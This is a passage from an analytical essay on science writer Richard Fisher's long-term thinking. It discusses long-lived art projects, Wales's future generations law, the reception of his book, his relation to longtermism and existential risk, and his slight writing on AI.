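The Time Pyramid in Wemding, a small town in southern Germany, takes less work over a much longer period. The artist Manfred Laber devised it in 1993, when the town was celebrating 1,200 years since its first written mention, to show how long that is. The plan is to place one block every ten years until there are 120. Atlas Obscura notes that it contains a picket fence error, which confuses the number of posts with the number of gaps between them. The first block was placed at the start, so 120 blocks take only 119 gaps of ten years, and the last is due in 3183, after 1,190 years rather than 1,200. The town has placed four so far, and the next is due in 2033. According to The New York Times' *Until A.D. 3183, This public sculpture is a work in progress*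 (2023), the townspeople use the pyramid's progress to mark periods of their own lives. One mother at the 2023 ceremony remembered attending the first at five or six.

The Long Now Foundation's 10,000 Year Clock relies more on engineering, and above all on durable materials. The inventor Danny Hillis designed it for the inside of a mountain in West Texas, where it should keep time unaided, powered by the temperature difference between day and night. Visitors must wind it to see the current time. Paterson's library depends instead on willing successors, an approach with an old precedent in the White Horse of Uffington, a chalk figure about 3,000 years old on an Oxfordshire hillside. Grass would cover the figure if people stopped maintaining it, and Long Now's London group travels there each year to help.

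### Symbolic projects and public powers

There is little evidence that such projects change decisions about anything else. Most of the testimony comes from people who attend the ceremonies, and they probably cared about the future already. Holtorf saw a message from one volunteer that read "long-term art is my religion". The clearest effect on a government is the contract that Oslo's leaders signed in 2022, which commits them and their successors to protect the forest and the library for 100 years. It was the city's first contract of that length, according to *The Future Library* (Paterson and Hovind, 2025). But it protects only the artwork and doesn't oblige Oslo to consider 2114 in its other decisions, such as where to build a road.

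A Welsh law, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, does something closer to this. It requires Welsh public bodies to take account of the long term, and it created the commissioner's post that Sophie Howe held when she spoke at Hay. The commissioner can review a public body's conduct, require information from it and make recommendations, but cannot veto a decision or fine anyone. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, unless it has good reason not to or decides on another course, and it must publish its response.

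Howe opposed a motorway relief road near Newport, which the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled in 2019. Drakeford cited its cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition mattered. Derek Walker succeeded Howe in 2023. In 2025, a year before the Welsh election, he published the assessment of public bodies that the Act requires every five years. The commissioner can still advise but not enforce. These powers are weak, but unlike a work of art, they do force a public body to explain itself.

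The better argument for symbolic projects is that they might indirectly help laws like the Welsh one, which will survive only while enough voters want them. Fisher thinks that people care about the unborn more easily in like-minded company, and that rituals carry beliefs from one generation to the next. Long-lived art might therefore help to produce such voters. This is plausible, but the ceremonies are poor evidence for it because they are full of people who are already enthusiasts.

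### "Deep civilization"

In the book, Fisher calls the society he hopes for a "deep civilization", one with a richer sense of its roots and of where it is heading. Its businesses pursue ethical and sustainable goals and resist short-term profit. Its politicians support policies that benefit all people and living creatures, in every period, not just their own voters. Its journalists supply context and depth instead of outrage, and its technologists try to connect generations. Fisher says societies are not ready for this yet. He thinks people find such a change hard to imagine partly because of the "end of history" illusion, in which they accept that they have changed a great deal since childhood but expect to stay much as they are now.

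Nearly all of this describes how people would behave, and little of it explains what would make them do so. That is a weakness, because Fisher himself argues that incentives often lead managers and politicians to neglect the future. The request to politicians is also too easy, since many policies help some people and harm others. A carbon tax raises bills now to spare people harm later, and a politician who wants to benefit everyone still has to decide how high to set it.

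Fisher gives more practical advice on work in the Psyche guide. He distinguishes between day-to-day tactics, a strategy for the next year or so, and a longer-term mission, which he says plenty of organisations neglect. He also recommends Focusing Capital on the Long-term, a Boston organisation whose research, he says, shows that organisations with long-view metrics thrive. The causation could run the other way, though, because a company that is already thriving can plan ahead more easily.

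### Reception

The press quotations on Fisher's website are all favourable. Josh Glancy of the Sunday Times called the book erudite and hoped that politicians would read it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in the TLS, found it "sprawling in its coverage, but clear throughout". Charles Foster, in the Literary Review, described it as a "war book" about the struggle for a view of time that gives people a chance of survival. The publisher, Headline, also quotes only praise. Authors and publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so the extracts are a poor guide to any objections the reviewers had. Some other endorsements come from people close to the work, such as Tom Chatfield, who wrote for the Deep Civilisation series, and Thomas Suddendorf, the psychologist Fisher draws on when discussing mental time travel.

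In The Psychologist, Ivan called the book absorbing, well researched and uplifting. Fisher qualified his argument in the interview, saying that people in the middle of a loss or a crisis sometimes need to be present-minded.

The New Zealand Listener's review, *Science writer Richard Fisher's case for taking a long-term view* (2023), is also warm, though it mentions the charge that longtermism is too detached from present suffering. It begins by calling longtermism the book's focus but ends by saying, more accurately, that Fisher concentrates on cathedral thinking and being a good ancestor. It also praises him as an exceptional storyteller whose stories carry the whole book. Some of those stories, such as the one about New York taxi drivers, are more persuasive than the evidence behind them.

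The Association of Professional Futurists gave *The Long View* one of its Most Significant Futures Works awards for 2023. Its members think about the future for a living, so the award shows professional respect more than it shows that the book won people over to long-term thinking. A 2024 issue of *The Geographer*, the Royal Scottish Geographical Society's magazine, also names the book as an inspiration, alongside William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The issue's title, *Long-Mindedness*, echoes Fisher's word "long-minded".

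## Longtermism, existential risk and AI: Fisher's position, 2023 to 2026

Fisher used to say "long-termist", as in the original title of his newsletter. He adopted "long-minded" partly because effective altruists had since given the earlier word a much narrower meaning, as The Good Men Project explains. "Long-termist" had also become controversial. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, and the philosopher Katie Steele (2022) describes in *Longtermism* the heavy media coverage and the endorsement from Elon Musk that it received. Three months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed.

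Fisher explained his position in a Vox essay, *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023), published in March, just before his book. He wrote that he had learned while working on the book that he was neither a longtermist nor a neartermist.

### The case for longtermism

Fisher summarises the longtermists' case in three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives better or worse. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, a guide from a careers organisation within effective altruism, supports the first premise with an example from Derek Parfit. Someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. The delay doesn't seem to make the harm any less real.

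The case for the strong version of longtermism multiplies a very large number of possible future people by a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Fisher writes that critics fear longtermists would put 100 trillion or more hypothetical future people ahead of the 8 billion alive now. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The project then saves 10 billion expected lives, more than everyone now living. That figure is an average over what might happen. The project makes no difference in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and saves the whole future in the remaining one. Longtermists often rely on expected value theory, which The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* summarises as the view that the best actions have the highest expected payoff. Anyone who accepts that view and these numbers should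 prefer the project to saving the life of every person on Earth, if saving them did nothing for later generations.

But Parfit's example isn't enough to support the sum, because the child in the wood exists and gets hurt, while if humanity died out, most of the 10 billion "lost" lives would belong to people who never existed. Someone can bury broken glass to protect future children and still doubt that anybody has a duty to make sure trillions of them exist. Fisher doesn't discuss this dispute, though it is why critics stress the word "hypothetical".

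### Neglecting the present

He does report one worry among critics, that longtermists could use such sums to justify neglecting people who are suffering now. The philosopher Peter Singer, himself a prominent effective altruist, shares this worry. Quoted in Salon (2022), he warns that looking at current problems in terms of existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing".

The other worry is fanaticism, or what effective altruists call "taking the train to crazy town". If the future could hold a septillion people (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save a trillion expected lives. Nobody could check whether a project had lowered the risk by so little, so a person who always followed this arithmetic could justify almost anything by guessing that it would.

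According to Fisher, longtermists reply that weaker versions of their view demand much less, since they treat the long-term future as one important priority among several. They also reply that much of what they fund is good for people alive today, who would be the first to suffer if the world ended. 80,000 Hours similarly says that the main upshot of longtermism is to deal urgently with present extinction risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, goes further and suggests that campaigners hardly need to appeal to the long term. If most of the danger falls before 2100, they can tell people that it may kill them and everyone they know.

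The second reply is good up to a point. Even if we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the same project saves 800,000 expected lives. If a health charity could save a life for $5,000 (an invented price), someone who cares only about the living should be willing to pay up to $4 billion for the project. Someone who also counts 100 trillion future lives should be willing to pay up to $50 trillion, a large part of what the whole world earns in a year. The two will agree about cheap precautions that governments have neglected, but disagree once those are in place and the next reduction in risk costs far more. The conflict that Fisher's critics describe is therefore real, even if it hasn't mattered much so far.

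### Neither longtermist nor neartermist

Within effective altruism, neartermists work on problems such as disease, poverty and factory farming. Fisher objects to the assumption that anyone who isn't a longtermist must side with the neartermists. He describes the framing of present against future generations only as "apparently zero-sum", and he gives the longtermists' answer. The Good Men Project overstates his position when it says he is attacking a basic tenet of effective altruism, that nobody can help future generations while helping present ones.

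Fisher himself starts from Burke's idea of a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. He contrasts this with what he calls a "god-like" view, in which one adds up everyone's welfare across time and tries to produce the most good. On Burke's view, people owe something to their successors because they belong to the same chain and have received a great deal from earlier generations. Fisher quotes John Stuart Mill, who told Parliament in 1866 that the world is lent to us and that we should pass it on "with interest". Fisher wrote for the Intergenerational Foundation that people who think about the chain of their ancestors and descendants stop seeing future generations as strangers.

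Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote parts of MacAskill's book, had already proposed a "Burkean longtermism". Fisher, by contrast, sees longtermism as a modern variant of a very old principle, and he collects examples from outside the West to show how old and widespread that principle is. One is the Seventh Generation principle, which supposedly goes back to the Great Law of the Iroquois Confederacy. People usually take it to mean considering the next seven generations, but some Native American scholars count the seven from a great-grandfather to a great-grandchild.

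A less familiar example comes from the researcher Cecil Abungu, whose team has been collecting cases of long-term thinking in Africa. Young Meru men in Kenya used to raid a neighbouring community's cattle every year, and they left some animals behind so that the next generation could go raiding too and win the same status. Abungu told Fisher that this was about flourishing more than survival. It is a lovely example of concern for the future, but an awkward one for Fisher, because the raiders were considerate towards their own successors while robbing their neighbours. A duty based on kinship and community will tend to be weaker where those ties are weaker, whereas adding up everyone's welfare, an approach Fisher dislikes, would at least include the neighbours.

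Fisher's partial answer is to insist that the long view should be "plural and democratic". He has met artists, scientists, Indigenous thinkers and people of faith who care about future generations for different reasons, and he calls them all long-minded, along with longtermists. The philosopher Alice Crary is much harsher in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). Like Fisher, she thinks longtermists present an old concern as their own innovation, since many political movements have long fought for a just and livable future. But she also thinks, as Fisher does not argue, that longtermism succeeds because it suits the economic arrangements that helped to create the dangers.

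Fisher suggests that longtermists might look at virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses more on good character than on rules or results. His "temporal virtues" are benevolence, conscientiousness, temperance and humility, practised for the sake of future people. Humility would help guard against fanaticism, because a humble person would distrust a calculation that depends on a one-in-a-trillion chance. Fisher says he isn't qualified to work out how these virtues fit with longtermism.

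How far Fisher is from longtermism depends on the version. He clearly rejects the strong version. The weaker claim, that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, is hard to distinguish from what he has argued since 2019. He refuses the label mainly because he reaches that conclusion by different reasoning and doesn't want to be associated with longtermism's population ethics. Refusing it is reasonable, but "not a longtermist" suggests a bigger disagreement than there is.

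### Choice as a legacy

Fisher's most definite proposal is that the greatest thing people can leave behind is choice. Nobody a century ago could have imagined all of today's needs and values, and he thinks people now are no better placed to predict those of their descendants. So he is wary of planning a utopia or steering the future. He says that if later generations can decide their own path within a sustainable world, "that is enough". In the Psyche guide, Fisher calls leaving choice the core principle he returns to when he is unsure about his daily decisions, and he gives climate change and the extinction of species as examples of things that remove possibilities.

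Longtermists want much of this too. MacAskill argues for keeping humanity's options open because today's moral views may be badly wrong. He and Fisher therefore both have reason to fear extinction, which would end every choice, and permanent tyranny, which would end most of them. Jacques Cousteau, whom Fisher admires, reached a similar view without either philosophy. In the 1990s he campaigned for a Bill of Rights for future generations, which gave the living a duty to prevent irreversible harm to life on Earth and to human freedom. One supporter built a wooden boat in France and sailed it to New York to deliver a barrel of petitions to the United Nations.

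The two aims could still conflict. Many longtermists want to keep options open as a means to a better future, and someone who was confident enough about what would be better might decide to close a few, which Fisher would object to. A longtermist who adds up welfare also has a reason to want a very large future population, whereas Fisher's principle protects the choices of whoever is born and gives no obvious reason to prefer 100 trillion people to 10 billion. It also doesn't explain what would be wrong with a generation that freely decided to have no children, since nobody would be left without a choice.

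Leaving future people free to choose also requires sacrifices in the present. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt argues that a liberal concern for future freedom probably justifies some restrictions on people alive now, for example to limit climate change. Schmidt also thinks that present and future freedom mostly go together, for practical as well as philosophical reasons, so the restrictions need not be excessive. This supports Fisher's belief that people don't usually have to choose between the two, although a restriction such as a fuel tax still makes drivers give something up.

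The principle is least helpful for ranking causes. Suppose a government has £1 billion and can spend it on flood defences, on a laboratory that watches for new diseases or on saving a rainforest. Each would preserve choices for somebody later, but there is no common unit for comparing them. Effective altruists ask how important a problem is, how neglected, and how tractable (how much progress extra money would buy). They have to do this because, as Steele puts it, the movement sets out to determine how individuals can *best* help the world. Their answers involve a lot of guesswork, but they do give a way to rank causes. Fisher says that long-mindedness "needn't involve making a choice" between the near term and the long term. People can indeed care about both at once, but the government still has to choose how to spend its £1 billion.

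Perhaps Fisher would leave the ranking to democratic debate. But future people can't take part in it, and he accuses present voters of neglecting them. He mentions several political remedies with approval, including the Welsh commissioner, a proposed future generations bill in the House of Lords, and the reforms that the political scientist Simon Caney has been exploring.

Some longtermists have moved in the same direction. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. They first defined "institutional longtermism" as making the long-term future a key moral priority when people build or shape institutions. In a later version, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) ask only that people give very long-term effects significant weight when they evaluate institutions. Fisher could probably accept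 this later version without changing his essay.

### The Open Philanthropy grants

Fisher discloses in the Vox essay that two career-development grants from Open Philanthropy supported *The Long View*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large American funder with close links to effective altruism. It paid the money directly to the book's research assistant and its international publicist. It recorded one grant as $45,000 for a publicity assistant to work on an upcoming book "featuring longtermism", and placed that grant under its work to build a community of people concerned with reducing global catastrophic risks.

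The word "featuring" is accurate because the book discusses longtermism, and the word doesn't imply that Fisher endorses the view. He disclosed the grants in the same essay where he said he wasn't a longtermist. A funder that wants more people to think about catastrophic risks could sensibly support a popular book on long-term thinking whether or not its author called himself a longtermist. The grants are worth knowing about because they helped publicise the book, and readers can judge his arguments on their merits.

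### Existential hope and doomism

Fisher is closer to the longtermists when he writes about existential risk. In an extract from *The Long View* that Big Think published, he says that when he talks about the deep future, people sometimes reply that it's all very well, but we'll all be gone. He calls the extreme form of this doomism, a pessimism that leaves people stuck in the present, apathetic, helpless or angry. It makes anyone who recommends the long view seem either far too optimistic or callous about today's problems.

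Fisher counters doomism with existential hope, the idea that the world could change radically for the better, just as an existential catastrophe would change it radically for the worse. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term in a 2015 paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so Fisher took it from the circle in which longtermism developed. He adds the condition that people must commit themselves to bringing the improvement about. He describes this work as preparing the ground, so that chances of a better world don't go unnoticed.

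Fisher's argument against doomism is mostly practical. He doesn't know how events will turn out, but he would rather act believing he can do something than believing he can't. This makes some sense, because people lose fairly little by trying to prevent a catastrophe that is certain, and trying may matter enormously if it isn't. The argument doesn't show that the danger is small, and Fisher doesn't say it is. He also points out that past generations faced injustices that must have felt overwhelming and that sometimes receded over a few lifetimes. In the Psyche guide, he connects doomism with a personality test in which "present-fatalistic" people agree with statements such as "it doesn't really matter what I do", and says this outlook goes with lower mental well-being.

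Fisher also reports that most of the scholars he has met who study the end of the world are "not doomist at all". They believe a long-term perspective is necessary to avoid catastrophe, and the prospect of future flourishing often motivates them. Fisher has edited and interviewed many of them, which makes his account of their outlook interesting, but it is weaker evidence about humanity's chances. People who think nothing can be done are unlikely to spend a career on prevention, and a researcher can put the odds of disaster quite high and still work to lower them.

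The extract is also more ambitious than the Vox essay. Fisher quotes Ord's view that a world without agony and injustice is only a lower bound on how good life could be, and he imagines humanity flourishing for millions of years. In the essay, a sustainable world in which people can choose is enough. He can hold both views if he hopes for the grander future but thinks people owe later generations only the ability to choose. But a very similar hope motivates longtermists, so someone who read the extract first might be surprised to learn that Fisher wasn't one.

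### Artificial intelligence

Fisher has written very little about AI. In November 2026, the selected writing on his website included one article on the subject, a BBC glossary called "The A-Z of AI: 30 terms you need to understand artificial intelligence". In the 2024 Psyche guide, he mentions "the threat of AI" once, alongside poverty in developing countries, as an example of what concerns effective altruists. He does not say there how serious he thinks the threat is.

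This is a noticeable difference from the longtermists, since 80,000 Hours names an AI disaster among the extinction risks that need urgent attention. But it doesn't show that Fisher disagrees with them, because the website's list is a selection, and he trained as a geologist and mostly writes about the Earth, time and psychology. He has also written less about the long term lately, and his newsletter seems to have stopped around 2024, after 27 issues.

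The technology essays Fisher commissions for Aeon sometimes deal with AI. He edited Deepak Varuvel Dennison's "Holes in the web", which is about the human knowledge missing from the internet and therefore from generative AI. The argument is Dennison's, and Fisher does not necessarily agree with it.
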